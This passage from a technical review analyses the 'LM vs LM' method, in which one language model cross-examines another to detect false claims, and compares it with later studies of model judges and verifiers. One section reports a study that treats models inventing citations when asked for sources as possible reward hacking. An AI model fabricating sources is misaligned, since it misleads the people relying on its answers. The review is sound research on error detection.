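Precision falls when the examinee makes fewer mistakes, as in the invented example in the first section. The PopQA scores allow the same calculation with real figures, starting from the number of true claims the examiner wrongly rejects.

On PopQA, 544 of every 1,000 claims ChatGPT made were false. The majority examiner caught 84% of these, or 457. Since its precision was 87%, it must have rejected 525 claims in total, including 68 true ones. That is 15% of the 456 true claims, a figure the appendix confirms.

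Now suppose that the examinee is wrong only 5% of the time and the examiner keeps the same rates. Of 1,000 claims, 50 are false, and the examiner rejects 42 of them. It also rejects 15% of the 950 true claims, about 142. Precision is then

42 / (42 + 142) ≈ 23%

More than three in four rejections would be mistakes. A system that deleted every rejected claim would delete 142 true statements along with 42 false ones. However, only about 1% of the accepted claims would be false. Such an examiner could be useful for deciding which claims to check against a source.

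The same rates probably wouldn't hold, because they varied a lot between the benchmarks. The ratio in the last column is the strength of a rejection as evidence, calculated in the same way as for a contradiction in the first section. All the figures are for majority votes:

| Examiner and benchmark | False claims rejected | True claims rejected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, LAMA | 76% | 3% | 27 |
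| ChatGPT, TriviaQA | 81% | 4% | 18 |
| ChatGPT, Natural Questions | 76% | 12–14% | 5–7 |
| ChatGPT, PopQA | 84% | 15% | 5.6 |
| GPT-3, LAMA | 78% | 5% | 17 |
| GPT-3, TriviaQA | 72% | 5% | 14 |
| GPT-3, Natural Questions | 77% | 20% | 3.8 |
| GPT-3, PopQA | 71% | 20% | 3.6 |

The examiners caught roughly the same share of false claims on all four benchmarks, but they rejected three to five times as many true claims on the benchmarks where the examinee was less accurate. This may be because a model that is right about an obscure film can still give wrong answers about its cast and director.

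If ChatGPT's rates on LAMA applied, precision for the examinee that is wrong 5% of the time would be 59% instead of 23%. Those rates may be the better estimate for such an examinee, since a model that rarely errs is presumably also accurate about the surrounding facts. But its few errors could be unusually hard to catch, and a benchmark on which the examinee is wrong a fifth of the time can't show whether they are.

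Cohen and colleagues also gave the examinee, GPT-3, three Wikipedia passages for each of the same Natural Questions items, which raised its accuracy from 50.1% to 66.4%. The examiner, also GPT-3, then had a precision of 87.5% and a recall of 75.7%. These figures imply that it rejected between 5% and 6% of the true claims, compared with 20% when the examinee had no passages.

So precision rose even though there were fewer errors to find. This is encouraging, but the examinee may have had the passages while it answered the examiner's questions. They would have helped it stay consistent, and a model answering from memory would not have that help.

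### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the full procedure on models from 2025 or 2026. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still uses LM vs LM as its main example of using several models to detect errors. The benchmark site Wizwand lists later scores under the title of Cohen and colleagues' paper, including an F1 of 76 on CRAG and 88 on FRAMES, two newer question-answering benchmarks. It's unclear which models produced these scores, or whether they come from the full procedure or only one of the simpler checks.

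Error detection is still hard for newer models. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) tested how well six models could find errors in real conversations without questioning the model that made them. Qwen-3-32B did best, but the paper concludes that such models aren't reliable detectors without further training or examples.

*Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) provides the closest recent evidence for the idea behind cross-examination. It tests nine models on closed-book questions that require several facts. Each model answers a question directly and then again by breaking it into steps, and if the two final answers conflict, the system replies "I don't know". This caught errors better than standard uncertainty measures, by both F1 and AUROC, including some that the models had stated with confidence. The result supports using contradictions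 as evidence of errors, but it can't show how well a newer model would cross-examine because the method has no examiner choosing questions.

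## What the examiners asked and which verdicts were wrong

The benchmark scores show only how often the examiners were wrong, so Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations, 48 by ChatGPT and 48 by GPT-3, to find out why. For each model and benchmark, they picked six that ended in the right verdict and six in the wrong one. They also published eight transcripts.

Half the verdicts in this sample are wrong, compared with roughly 8–24% of ChatGPT's single-run verdicts in the full benchmarks. That makes the sample useful for studying mistakes, but its mix of question types may differ from that of ordinary examinations.

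The sample is also small. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) use simulated data to show that the usual formula for error bars gives ranges that are too narrow for fewer than a few hundred cases. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which gives a range of 61% to 85% for a frequency of 75% in 48 examinations. Cohen and colleagues don't report how many people read the examinations or how often they agreed.

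### Five kinds of question

One examination can contain several kinds of question, so the percentages don't add up to 100.

| What the examiner did | ChatGPT | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Restated the claim as a question | about 60% | about 60% |
| Repeated a question in other words | about half | about half |
| Tested something the claim implies | 87.5% of correct detections | 70% of correct detections |
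| Broke the claim into parts | about 75% (70% of correct detections) | about 10% (33% of correct detections) |
| Asked for evidence | about 30% | about 30% |

Cohen and colleagues don't define "correct detections", but the term probably means false claims that the examiner rejected. Judging by the benchmark scores, the sample should contain about eight of these per model, which would make ChatGPT's 87.5% seven out of eight. The term can't mean all 24 right verdicts per model, because GPT-3 would then have broken the claim into parts in eight examinations (33% of 24), and it did so in only about five of its 48.

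### Asking the same thing again

The examiner checked the claim that the first *Fast and Furious* film came out in 2001 by asking for the year of release. This can expose an error if the examinee's answer depends on chance or on the wording of the question.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) give an example in *SAC3* where the wording mattered. They asked a model "Is 3691 a prime number?" three times, and each time it wrongly answered no. When they asked whether 3691's only factors were itself and one, it correctly answered yes. Resampling the original question would have missed the error. Rewording doesn't help if the model gives the same wrong answer to every phrasing, which a later section covers.

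Examiners also repeated questions. One examiner, checking who wrote the screenplay for *Winner*, asked who the credited screenwriter was and then asked who was credited with writing the screenplay. Cohen and colleagues consider this desirable because a different second answer would reveal an inconsistency. However, an examinee that answers all the questions in one reply will probably just repeat its first answer, so asking the repeated question in a separate prompt would be a better test.

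### Testing what the claim implies

If a claim is true, everything it implies is also true. The examiner can ask about one of these implications, and if the examinee denies it, the denial is evidence against the claim.

Some implications of a claim are much more useful to check than others. For the claim that Ben Affleck directed *The Town*, the examiner asked whether he was known for directing any movies. He has directed several, so the right answer would be yes even if someone else had directed *The Town*. The question could only have exposed a false claim if it had named someone who doesn't direct.

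ChatGPT did better with the claim that Augustus was the first Roman emperor to have a beard. It asked whether any records or paintings show him with one. The examinee reported none and added that Augustus promoted a clean-shaven look, and ChatGPT rejected the claim. The question worked because the answer would probably have been different if the claim had been true.

Examiners asked about a claim's implications in most of their correct detections, but Cohen and colleagues don't report how often examiners did so when they missed an error. Without that figure, we can't tell whether these questions helped.

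Models write many questions that can't reveal a contradiction. Villa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Examiner*, had several models write follow-up questions about another model's explanations of its answers, and three people graded each question. Llama-3 did best, with 38% of its questions getting full marks, which meant that the question could reveal a contradiction and its expected answer was correct. Another 45% were coherent yes/no questions that could not have revealed a contradiction. The explanations were about short invented scenarios, so the percentages may differ for factual claims.

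### Breaking the claim into parts

One examinee claimed that Edmund is the second oldest of the Pevensie children in *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*. The examiner asked for their birth order, then their ages, and then who came second. The correct order is Peter, Susan, Edmund, Lucy, so an examinee that lists them correctly contradicts its claim. An examination should have its clearest advantage over resampling in cases like this, because the examinee might answer "Edmund" every time it is asked only for the second oldest.

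The difference between 75% of ChatGPT's examinations and 10% of GPT-3's is far too large to be due to chance. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this difference might be a key reason for ChatGPT's better scores. But they compared only two examiners, which also differed in their training, their prompts and the claims they examined. Testing the idea would require giving one examiner the same claims with and without instructions to break them down.

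The figures for ChatGPT alone don't support the idea either. It broke the claim into parts in 70% of its correct detections, slightly less often than in its examinations overall. GPT-3 did so more often in correct detections (33% compared with 10%), but that 33% probably represents only about three examinations.

Researchers have tested decomposition directly on a related task, checking a claim against supplied evidence. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, split complex rumours from Twitter into parts and had a model judge the whole rumour. Splitting helped when each part came with passages that people had selected for it. It didn't help, and often made the verdicts worse, when every part came with the same evidence for the whole rumour.

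In cross-examination, the examinee's answers replace the selected passages. They do address each part separately, but they may be false. Akhter and colleagues also found that a wrong label on one part harmed the final verdict more than a cautious "unverified" did. If this carries over, an examinee that answers "I don't know" when asked the children's ages does less harm than one that guesses.

Sub-questions can also miss the main point of a claim. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), which tested numerical claims, adding yes/no sub-questions made verification worse, mainly because some of them concerned side issues and the model's reasoning moved away from the central fact.

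### Asking for evidence

The examiner asked whether any evidence or documentation supported the claim that Bill Blake wrote the screenplay for *Cover Up*. Such a question can expose an error if the examinee admits that it has no evidence, as it did for the claim about Augustus's beard, but it may also lead the examinee to invent evidence.

Newer models still do this. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked 900 questions of twelve open-weight models, some only pretrained and some also post-trained. In the post-trained models, asking for at least two citations raised the estimated share of answers with a fabricated or misused citation from 34% to 74%. That rate was 28 percentage points higher than with a prompt that asked for an equally long answer but didn't mention sources. The largest of these models had 70 billion parameters, and none were closed commercial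 models.

*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models, including commercial ones, by asking them for the missing reference in passages from biomedical papers. Without web search, the models invented a reference in 55% of their responses, and the five models released in 2026 did so in 35%. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in only 10%, largely because it declined to answer about half the time. So an examiner shouldn't count a citation in a claim's favour until something outside the examination has confirmed that the source exists.

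If no such check is possible, the examiner can question the examinee about the source. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2023) describes asking a model several times who wrote the work it cited. If the answers agree, the model has probably seen the work in training. It may be safer to compare only the first authors, though. Topaz and colleagues found that when a reference led to a real paper, the author list was correct in only 52% of cases. The models usually got the first author right and invented the others.

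### A false claim that passed

ChatGPT claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices (corners), but the correct number is six. As examiner, ChatGPT asked about the number of faces, edges and vertices, and whether all the vertices were the same distance from the centre. The examinee correctly gave eight faces and 12 edges, but it repeated that there were eight vertices, with three edges meeting at each. The examiner accepted the claim.

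The answers about vertices agreed with the claim, but the examination did contain contradictions. In any convex solid, the numbers of vertices (V), edges (E) and faces (F) satisfy Euler's formula:

V − E + F = 2

The examinee's numbers give 8 − 12 + 8 = 4. With the correct six vertices, the result is 2.

The other contradiction can be found just by counting vertices. In its last answer, the examinee described two types, one at the corners and one at the centre of each face. An octahedron has eight faces, so the face centres alone would give eight vertices, and the corners would bring the total above eight.

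So the examiner had asked good enough questions to refute the claim, but it didn't combine the answers. A better reasoner might have caught this error without asking more questions, though it might also have already known how many vertices an octahedron has.

### True claims that failed

GPT-3 conducted two examinations that look almost the same:

| | Igor Stravinsky | Cristiano Ronaldo |
|---|---|---|
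| Claim | A Croatian composer born in Zagreb (false) | Joined Manchester United in 2003 (true) |
| Restated question | Where was he born? | Which club did he join in 2003? |
| Answer | Oranienbaum, Russia | Sporting CP |
| Next question | What nationality were his parents? | Is there any proof? |
| Answer | Both were Russian | Official documents and news articles |
| Verdict | Reject (right) | Reject (wrong) |

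In both cases, the examinee contradicted its claim as soon as the examiner restated it as a question, and the examiner treated the later answer as correct. The resulting verdict was correct for the Stravinsky claim but wrong for the one about Ronaldo, who left Sporting for Manchester United in 2003. A contradiction alone doesn't show which statement is false, so always trusting the later one will sometimes lead to rejecting true claims.

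The second question gave the examiner a chance to tell the two cases apart. The nationality of Stravinsky's parents was a separate fact that fitted a birth in Russia better than one in Zagreb. Asking for proof that Ronaldo had joined Sporting did not help, because the examinee could claim to have documents whether or not the statement was true. A more useful question would have been which club he left in 2003, or where he played the following season. The examiner could also have shown the examinee both statements and asked which was right.

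GPT-3 made a similar mistake with the true claim that the Statue of Freedom tops the United States Capitol. The examinee's first answer supported the claim, describing a bronze statue of "the Roman goddess Freedom". When the examiner asked whether the figure was known as the Statue of Freedom, the examinee replied that it was called the Statue of Liberty. The examiner rejected the claim because of this answer, despite the earlier one.

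Zhang and colleagues show that ChatGPT can answer a question about US senators correctly and then give several wrong answers when sampled again. Each additional question in a cross-examination is therefore another chance for the examinee to make a mistake, which could lead the examiner to reject a true claim.

### One of several songwriters

The claim that Irish songwriter Ben Findon wrote "I'm in the Mood for Dancing" failed for a different reason. The examinee listed Findon, Mike Myers and Robert Puzey as the songwriters. The examiner rejected the claim because Findon was only one of them.

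Whether this was a mistake depends on how you read "written by". The examiner rejects the claim in both versions of the paper, but Cohen and colleagues changed the claim's label. In the May 2023 version, they labelled it correct, which makes the rejection an error. In the published version, they call it partly correct, label it incorrect and present the examination as a success.

The examinee also described Findon as British, while the claim called him Irish. He may be both, as some people from Northern Ireland are, but the discrepancy was at least worth a follow-up question. Instead, the examiner asked for more sources crediting Findon as a co-writer, which wasn't in dispute.

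ChatGPT was less strict about the claim that "the producer of *Precious* was Lee Daniels". The examinee listed six producers, including Daniels, and the examiner accepted the claim, even though "the producer" suggests a single person at least as strongly as "written by" does. This inconsistency makes verdicts hard to predict. If shared credit matters for an application, its developers could say in the examiner's prompt whether an incomplete answer counts as correct.

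In the *Precious* examination, the examinee also wrongly credited Daniels with the Academy Award for Best Picture in 2010, which *The Hurt Locker* won. This made the claim look better supported than it was, but the error did no harm because the claim was true anyway.

### How often the examinee's answers were wrong

Cohen and colleagues also counted how often the examinee answered at least one of the examiner's questions incorrectly. The last column is an estimate of how many examinations of each type they read, based on the single-run scores and the assumption that they sampled the right and wrong verdicts at random for each model and benchmark.

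| Claim | Verdict | Share with a wrong answer | Estimated number in sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | Reject (right) | about 50% | 16 |
| False | Accept (wrong) | about 80% | 30 |
| True | Reject (wrong) | 45% | 18 |
| True | Accept (right) | not reported | 32 |

The examiners received wrong answers for about 14% of all true claims. By these estimates, the rejected true claims alone account for about eight of the 50, or 16%, which leaves almost no wrong answers among the true claims that the examiners accepted.

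The same shares give a rough idea of how much wrong answers help false claims to pass. In single runs, the examiners caught about 70 of every 100 false claims. About 35 of those 70 examinations would contain a wrong answer, as would 24 of the 30 that missed the error. The examiners therefore caught

35 / (35 + 24) ≈ 59%

of false claims when the examinee gave a wrong answer, and

35 / (35 + 6) ≈ 85%

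when all its answers were right. The gap could be much smaller or larger, because the Wilson interval is 28–72% for eight out of 16 and 63–90% for 24 out of 30.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that the failures occur because the examinee may have learned a large set of false facts that agree with one another, leaving the examiner no inconsistency to find. The 80% figure fits this explanation, but it counts wrong answers whether or not they agree. The octahedron examination, for example, is included in that 80% even though its answers conflicted. Determining how many failures were the examiner's fault would require counting the accepted false claims whose examinations contained a contradiction.

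In the remaining 20% of accepted false claims, the examinee answered every question correctly, but the examiner either asked nothing that could refute the claim or missed the significance of an answer.

More surprisingly, 55% of the rejected true claims had no wrong answers either. Some of these claims may have been read too strictly, and others may have received unclear verdicts, which the program counts as rejections. Although true claims seem to be rejected more often without a wrong answer than with one, the published transcripts contain no undisputed example of such a rejection.

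Another of Cohen and colleagues' experiments supports the idea that false claims survive because the examinee doesn't know the surrounding facts. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-3 to answer the benchmark questions incorrectly on purpose, and then examined the resulting claims. In these cases the model may well know the truth, so its other answers should give the false claim away. The table shows the share of false claims that majority votes rejected:

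| Examiner and type of claim | LAMA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, genuine mistakes | 75.8% | 80.8% | 76.1% | 84.0% |
| ChatGPT, deliberate falsehoods | 87.1% | 98.6% | 94.2% | 93.9% |
| GPT-3, genuine mistakes | 77.9% | 72.1% | 76.8% | 71.4% |
| GPT-3, deliberate falsehoods | 75.8% | 98.5% | 92.0% | 88.0% |

Deliberate falsehoods were easier to catch in seven of the eight comparisons, often by a wide margin. However, some were absurd, such as the claim that Fontenay is in Antarctica, which an examiner could reject from its own knowledge regardless of the examinee's answers.

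## How results depend on the examiner's strength

It is hard to say why a stronger examiner does better. It may ask better questions, such as which club Ronaldo left in 2003. It may read the answers better and notice, for example, that no octahedron can have eight faces, 12 edges and eight vertices. Or it may already know whether the claim is true, since an examiner can also reject a claim from its own knowledge.

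A stronger examiner is better at cross-examination only if it asks better questions or interprets the examinee's answers better. Knowing the fact would help it just as much if the examinee never answered anything. If this knowledge explains most of the benefit, asking the stronger model the original question would take less compute. The method would also be of little use for checking the strongest models, since no examiner would know more than they do.

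### The same examiner without questions

A control for the examiner's own knowledge is to have the same examiner judge the same claims without any questioning. If it catches 75% of false claims with questioning and 60% without, and raises equally many false alarms both ways, the questioning accounts for 15 percentage points and the examiner's own knowledge for the other 60.

In a control where the examiner has no answers to read, it will often reply that it can't tell. LM vs LM counts such unclear verdicts as rejections, so the control's results should list them separately. Otherwise, the examiner will seem to have caught errors that it failed to judge.

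A further experiment could test question writing and judging separately by having one model write the questions and another give the verdict, then swapping their roles. The choice of question writer probably matters, since the best two set-ups that Villa and colleagues tested produced much better follow-up questions than the rest.

Cohen and colleagues ran neither experiment. When one model plays both roles, though, the "Are you sure?" check is close to the missing control, because it uses the same model without the cross-examination. It missed most of the false claims that LM vs LM caught. The match isn't exact, since the check asks the examinee about a claim it has just made, while the examiner gets the claim in a fresh prompt with a different task.

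### ChatGPT examining LLaMA-7B

The third pairing of Cohen and colleagues has a stronger examiner. LLaMA-7B was much less accurate than ChatGPT, and between 46% and 75% of its claims were false, depending on the benchmark. Each cell gives F1, with precision and recall in brackets, in per cent:

| Method | LAMA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 46.9 (61.4 / 38.0) | 44.8 (60.0 / 35.7) | 24.8 (71.1 / 15.0) | 23.9 (74.8 / 14.2) |
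| "I don't know" | 51.9 (61.6 / 44.8) | 43.0 (62.0 / 32.9) | 20.4 (64.4 / 12.1) | 26.8 (66.7 / 16.8) |
| "I don't know" with examples | 52.5 (56.6 / 49.0) | 55.5 (58.9 / 52.5) | 59.1 (66.2 / 53.4) | 57.3 (66.8 / 50.1) |
| Word probabilities | 64.0 (54.9 / 76.7) | 68.4 (56.9 / 85.8) | 63.9 (64.4 / 63.5) | 58.6 (64.6 / 53.6) |
| LM vs LM, no follow-ups | 72.0 (79.7 / 65.7) | 74.6 (80.0 / 69.8) | 70.7 (79.4 / 63.7) | 77.1 (83.3 / 71.8) |
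| LM vs LM, one run | 73.0 (81.1 / 66.4) | 75.2 (80.1 / 70.8) | 71.7 (79.3 / 65.5) | 78.8 (84.9 / 73.6) |
| LM vs LM, majority | 78.1 (82.9 / 73.9) | 78.5 (80.3 / 76.8) | 78.7 (83.7 / 74.2) | 82.5 (88.3 / 77.4) |

LM vs LM scores highest in every comparison. Follow-up questions add roughly one point and voting roughly five, about the same as when the models examined themselves. But the simpler checks all rely on LLaMA's own uncertainty, while ChatGPT gives the verdicts in LM vs LM, so the table compares two models as well as two kinds of method. A fair baseline would have been ChatGPT judging LLaMA's claims without asking any questions.

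LLaMA's checks of its own claims were also a very weak baseline. On PopQA, 75.1% of LLaMA's claims were false, and 65–75% of the claims these checks flagged were false, so flagging claims at random would have been at least as precise.

Rejecting every claim is a tougher comparison, because so many of LLaMA's claims were false. Its F1 follows from the share of false claims, as with the earlier benchmark scores. The rest of this table is calculated from the published precision and recall of the majority version:

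| | LAMA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 46.1% | 51.6% | 66.2% | 75.1% |
| F1, reject everything | 63.1 | 68.1 | 79.7 | 85.8 |
| F1, majority | 78.1 | 78.5 | 78.7 | 82.5 |
| Right verdicts, majority | 81% | 78% | 73% | 75% |
| True claims rejected | 13% | 20% | 28% | 31% |
| True among accepted claims | 80% | 76% | 59% | 50% |

On PopQA, rejecting every claim scores about three points higher on F1 than the majority version, and accuracy is nearly the same (75.1% for rejecting every claim and 75.3% for the examiner). On Natural Questions, rejecting every claim scores one point higher on F1, although the examiner is more accurate (73% against 66%).

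The examination had some value even though it was only as accurate as rejecting every claim, which would leave a user with no answers. The examiner accepted 69% of LLaMA's true PopQA claims, and half of the claims it accepted were true, compared with a quarter of all LLaMA's claims. But because the other half were false, surviving three examinations is a poor guarantee that a claim is true.

ChatGPT was also worse at telling true claims from false ones when it examined LLaMA than when it examined itself. It rejected 13–31% of LLaMA's true claims and 3–15% of its own true claims. On LAMA, it was about six times as likely to reject a false claim as a true one when the claims came from LLaMA, and 27 times as likely when they were its own. On PopQA, the ratios were 2.5 and 5.6.

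The likely reason is that LLaMA often got the side questions wrong even when its claim was right. It may also have answered badly because Meta had only pretrained it, without training it to follow instructions. This is hard to check because none of the published transcripts has LLaMA as the examinee. Whatever the cause, a stronger examiner did not make up for LLaMA's unreliable answers.

### How much ChatGPT could have known already

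The accuracy figures put a limit on how much of this result ChatGPT's knowledge can explain. On PopQA, ChatGPT itself answered 45.6% of the questions correctly. Even if LLaMA had got every one of those questions wrong, they would cover only

45.6 / 75.1 ≈ 61%

of LLaMA's false claims. More realistically, ChatGPT knew most of what LLaMA knew. If it knew all of it, the share falls to

(45.6 − 24.9) / 75.1 ≈ 28%

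The majority examination rejected 77% of LLaMA's false PopQA claims. So at least 16 of those 77 percentage points, and possibly almost 50, came from claims where ChatGPT would not have answered correctly itself.

Something other than being able to give the right answer must have led to those rejections. The questioning is a plausible cause, but there are others. A model can recognise a wrong answer without being able to give the right one, just as a person may be sure that Spielberg didn't write a certain film without knowing who did. ChatGPT also rejected 31% of the true claims, so it probably caught some of the false ones only because it rejects claims too readily.

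The calculation sets no limit on LAMA, because ChatGPT answered 80.9% of those questions correctly, and these could include every claim that LLaMA got wrong.

### Judges that ask nothing

Newer experiments show how much a judge depends on its own knowledge when it can't ask questions. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had people mark 1,200 answers to questions in finance, mathematics and reasoning, then tested how well models graded the same answers. They measured agreement by kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

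When GPT-4o graded answers to questions it had answered correctly, its kappa was 0.46. On questions it had got wrong, its kappa fell to 0.21. For Llama 3.3 70B, kappa fell from 0.62 to 0.21. When the prompt included a correct answer written by a person, both models reached about 0.7, even on the questions they couldn't answer. So they graded these questions poorly because they didn't know the answers, not because they couldn't grade.

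Another way to deal with the confound is to ask the examiner each original question first, then report results separately for the questions it answered correctly and incorrectly. If cross-examination works as intended, it should still catch errors on the questions the examiner got wrong. Anyone with the LM vs LM records for ChatGPT and LLaMA could do this without running new examinations.

Leaving the original question out of the prompt doesn't stop the examiner from judging a claim against its own answer, which may be wrong. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) tested 15 models as judges of each other's worked solutions and found that judges tend to produce their own solution first and compare. In 39% of the sampled wrongful rejections on hard problems, the judge's own solution contained a mistake. An examiner in LM vs LM could easily produce its own answer too, since a claim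 like "Bailey Peninsula is in Antarctica" makes the question obvious.

The same experiments show that weak models' errors are easier to detect. When judging mathematics solutions, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong ones from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues explain that weak models often contradict themselves within a solution, while strong models make an early mistake and then reason from it consistently.

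LM vs LM doesn't show this pattern. With majority voting, ChatGPT caught a slightly smaller share of LLaMA's false claims than of its own on all four benchmarks. LM vs LM may differ because its examiner starts with a one-sentence claim and has to ask for more before any contradictions can appear, while a worked solution can already contain them.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) argue for using a second model as the judge. They tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, showing each judge a problem and a solution. Models gained the least from checking their own work, and judges from other model families helped more. Strong models were especially prone to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family.

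Lu and colleagues also found that checking helps more in mathematics and logic than in factual recall. A completed Sudoku is faster to check than to solve, but they conclude that checking a factual answer such as a birthplace takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it. This applies to a judge who sees only the answer. Cross-examination gives the judge more statements to compare, so good questions can help most with factual recall.

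### Claims that were false on purpose

The test on deliberate falsehoods looks at first like a comparison of examiners. The previous section gave the results for majority votes. Single runs rejected these shares of the falsehoods:

| Examiner | LAMA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 65.7% | 98.4% | 89.9% | 83.1% |
| ChatGPT | 83.6% | 97.9% | 90.4% | 88.8% |

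ChatGPT was 18 points ahead of GPT-3 on LAMA and slightly behind on TriviaQA. Each model examined only falsehoods it had written, so GPT-3 may have done worse on LAMA because it was the weaker examiner or because its falsehoods were more plausible. To find out which, Cohen and colleagues would have had to give both examiners the same claims.

The test also contains no true claims, so an examiner that rejected everything would score 100%. The test can therefore show that an examiner misses false claims, but not that the examiner can distinguish false claims from true ones.

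Deliberate falsehoods were mostly easier to catch than genuine mistakes, perhaps because the examinee could have given the correct answer. The examiner is the same model, so it may be able to reject the false claim without any questioning. For example, GPT-3 can probably identify Alessandro Volta as the person who demonstrated the first modern electric battery, and so reject its own claim that Thomas Edison did. When a mistake is genuine, usually neither the examiner nor the examinee has the right answer.

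The prompt also made the falsehoods easier to attack. For ordinary questions, it instructed the model to give a wrong answer phrased "as an argument", and the model often added a reason. For instance, GPT-3 wrote that the golfer Louis Oosthuizen is American because he was born in the United States. An examiner can refute that by asking about his nationality or birthplace. For LAMA, whose items are sentences with a gap, the prompt called only for a wrong completion, which may partly explain why both examiners scored lowest on it.

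Some of the "falsehoods" may not have been false. A program checked only that each claim did not contain the benchmark's answer or any of its aliases. One of GPT-3's supposed falsehoods is "Red Velvet is a type of cake", which is true. The question was presumably about the South Korean pop group, but the examiner never sees the question. An examiner that correctly accepts such a claim is marked wrong, which lowers its score.

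### Comparing the answers of two models

If a second model helps because of what it knows, one could use that knowledge directly. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) put the same question to a target model, whose errors they want to detect, and a verifier model. Each model answers ten times. A small language model, trained to recognise when one sentence follows from another, then measures how far the answers agree. The verifier never sees the target's claim, and neither model questions the other.

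Existing methods that resample only the target apparently leave little more to extract from its answers. A neural network trained on correct labels, and given only the agreement among the target's ten answers, did barely better than the best of these methods.

Adding Llama-3-70B as a verifier raised AUROC substantially, by up to about 0.10 on TriviaQA and on SQuAD, another question-answering benchmark, and by 0.07 on Natural Questions. The experiment covered 20 pairs of models, all from 2023 and 2024, and used GPT-4 to label answers as right or wrong.

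Even a verifier weaker than the target helped. A weak model is often wrong, but it is unlikely to give the same wrong answer as the target unless the two share a misconception, so agreement between them is evidence that the answer is right. Xue and colleagues consult the verifier only when the target's own answers are neither clearly consistent nor clearly inconsistent. Consulting a strong verifier more often always improved detection, but consulting a weak one more often improved it only up to a point and then made it worse.

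This method has no step that corresponds to asking good questions or reading a transcript, so its gains come from the second model's knowledge of the answers. Some of ChatGPT's success with LLaMA could also come from knowing the answers. The method uses ten verifier answers for each question checked, which takes about as much computation as a single cross-examination, so it is a natural baseline for LM vs LM.

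### Reviews by newer models

The models in Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, are more recent. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean (program code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts), and each then received five planted errors, one of them factual. Four models reviewed the pieces, including Claude itself in a new session without the conversation that had produced the text. Every reviewer went through each piece three times:

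| Reviewer | Factual errors found | F1, all five error types |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, new session | 48% | 28.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35% | 24.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 26.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58% | 32.3 |

The reviewer read the piece and listed its errors, but nobody questioned the model that had written it, so these reviews were not cross-examinations either.

The strongest outside reviewer found the most factual errors and the lightweight one found the fewest. But there were only 30 factual errors, so GPT-5.4's lead over Claude amounts to about three of them, and Song did not test these differences for significance. The difference between the two in overall F1 was not significant. GPT-5.4 also had the original request to read along with the text, while Claude had only the text. (The F1 scores are low partly because a reviewer that found a real but unplanted error got a false alarm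 for it.)

Starting a new session did not clearly help. Claude scored 28.6 when it reviewed its text in a new session and 27.1 when it did so in the original session, a difference that could easily be chance. If this carries over to cross-examination, using the same model as examiner with a fresh prompt may not help much by itself, and any benefit would have to come from the questions.

Song also tried to find out whether a different model helps because it is different or because it is better. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 57% of all planted errors, compared with 43% for two reviews by Claude, but the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. The study used only one model at each level of ability, so it can't separate the two explanations.

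A smaller test used twelve news articles that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already assessed and that contained 43 known errors. Over three reviews, GPT-5.4 found 77% of the errors, Claude in a new session found 56%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash found 51%. For each model, only 13–16% of the problems it reported matched an error on PolitiFact's list.

Gaps in the outside reviewers' own knowledge also caused about 9% of their false alarms, by a rough keyword count. In most of these, the reviewer said that a tool or feature connected with Claude did not exist. An examiner that relies on its own knowledge could likewise reject a true claim because the fact is newer than its training text. Reading the examinee's answers might prevent this if the examiner gives them enough weight.

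### Small examiners

Cohen and colleagues expect their method to work less well with small models. Both the examinee and the examiner, especially the examiner, have to follow instructions and reason over a fairly long text, which in 2023 mostly only models with more than ten billion parameters could do. They did not test a small examiner and used LLaMA-7B only as an examinee.

Later work on judges that ask no questions partly supports the idea that stronger models make better examiners. Zhou and colleagues tested judges with 2 to 72 billion parameters, as well as GPT-4o, whose size isn't public. In general, the better a model was at solving problems, the better it judged other models' solutions, but on the hardest problems strong judges did hardly better than weak ones. Lu and colleagues found that larger judges rejected fewer correct answers but did not reliably accept fewer wrong ones.

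A test of small examiners would need to report other metrics besides F1. A model that struggles with the task will probably give more unclear verdicts, which count as rejections. An examiner that never reached a clear verdict would reject every claim, and on LLaMA's PopQA claims this would give it an F1 of 86.

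## Later systems that plan their questions

An examiner in LM vs LM has to think of questions, interpret the answers, decide whether to ask more and reach a verdict. Three later systems replace most of this with a fixed plan. In *InterrogateLLM* (Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues, 2024), a model works backwards from an answer to the question. In ConFactCheck, from *Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025), a model answers a new question about each name, date and number in a text. Cross-Examiner, by Villa and colleagues, turns patterns in a model's explanation into yes/no questions.

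None of the three is a multi-turn examination of a factual claim. InterrogateLLM and ConFactCheck check facts, but they never use one answer to choose the next question. Cross-Examiner tests whether a model is consistent with its own explanation, which can be false even when the model passes.

### From the answer back to the question

InterrogateLLM checks an answer by working backwards from it. If a model can correctly list a film's cast, it should also be able to name the film when given that cast. If the cast was made up, the model will probably name a different film.

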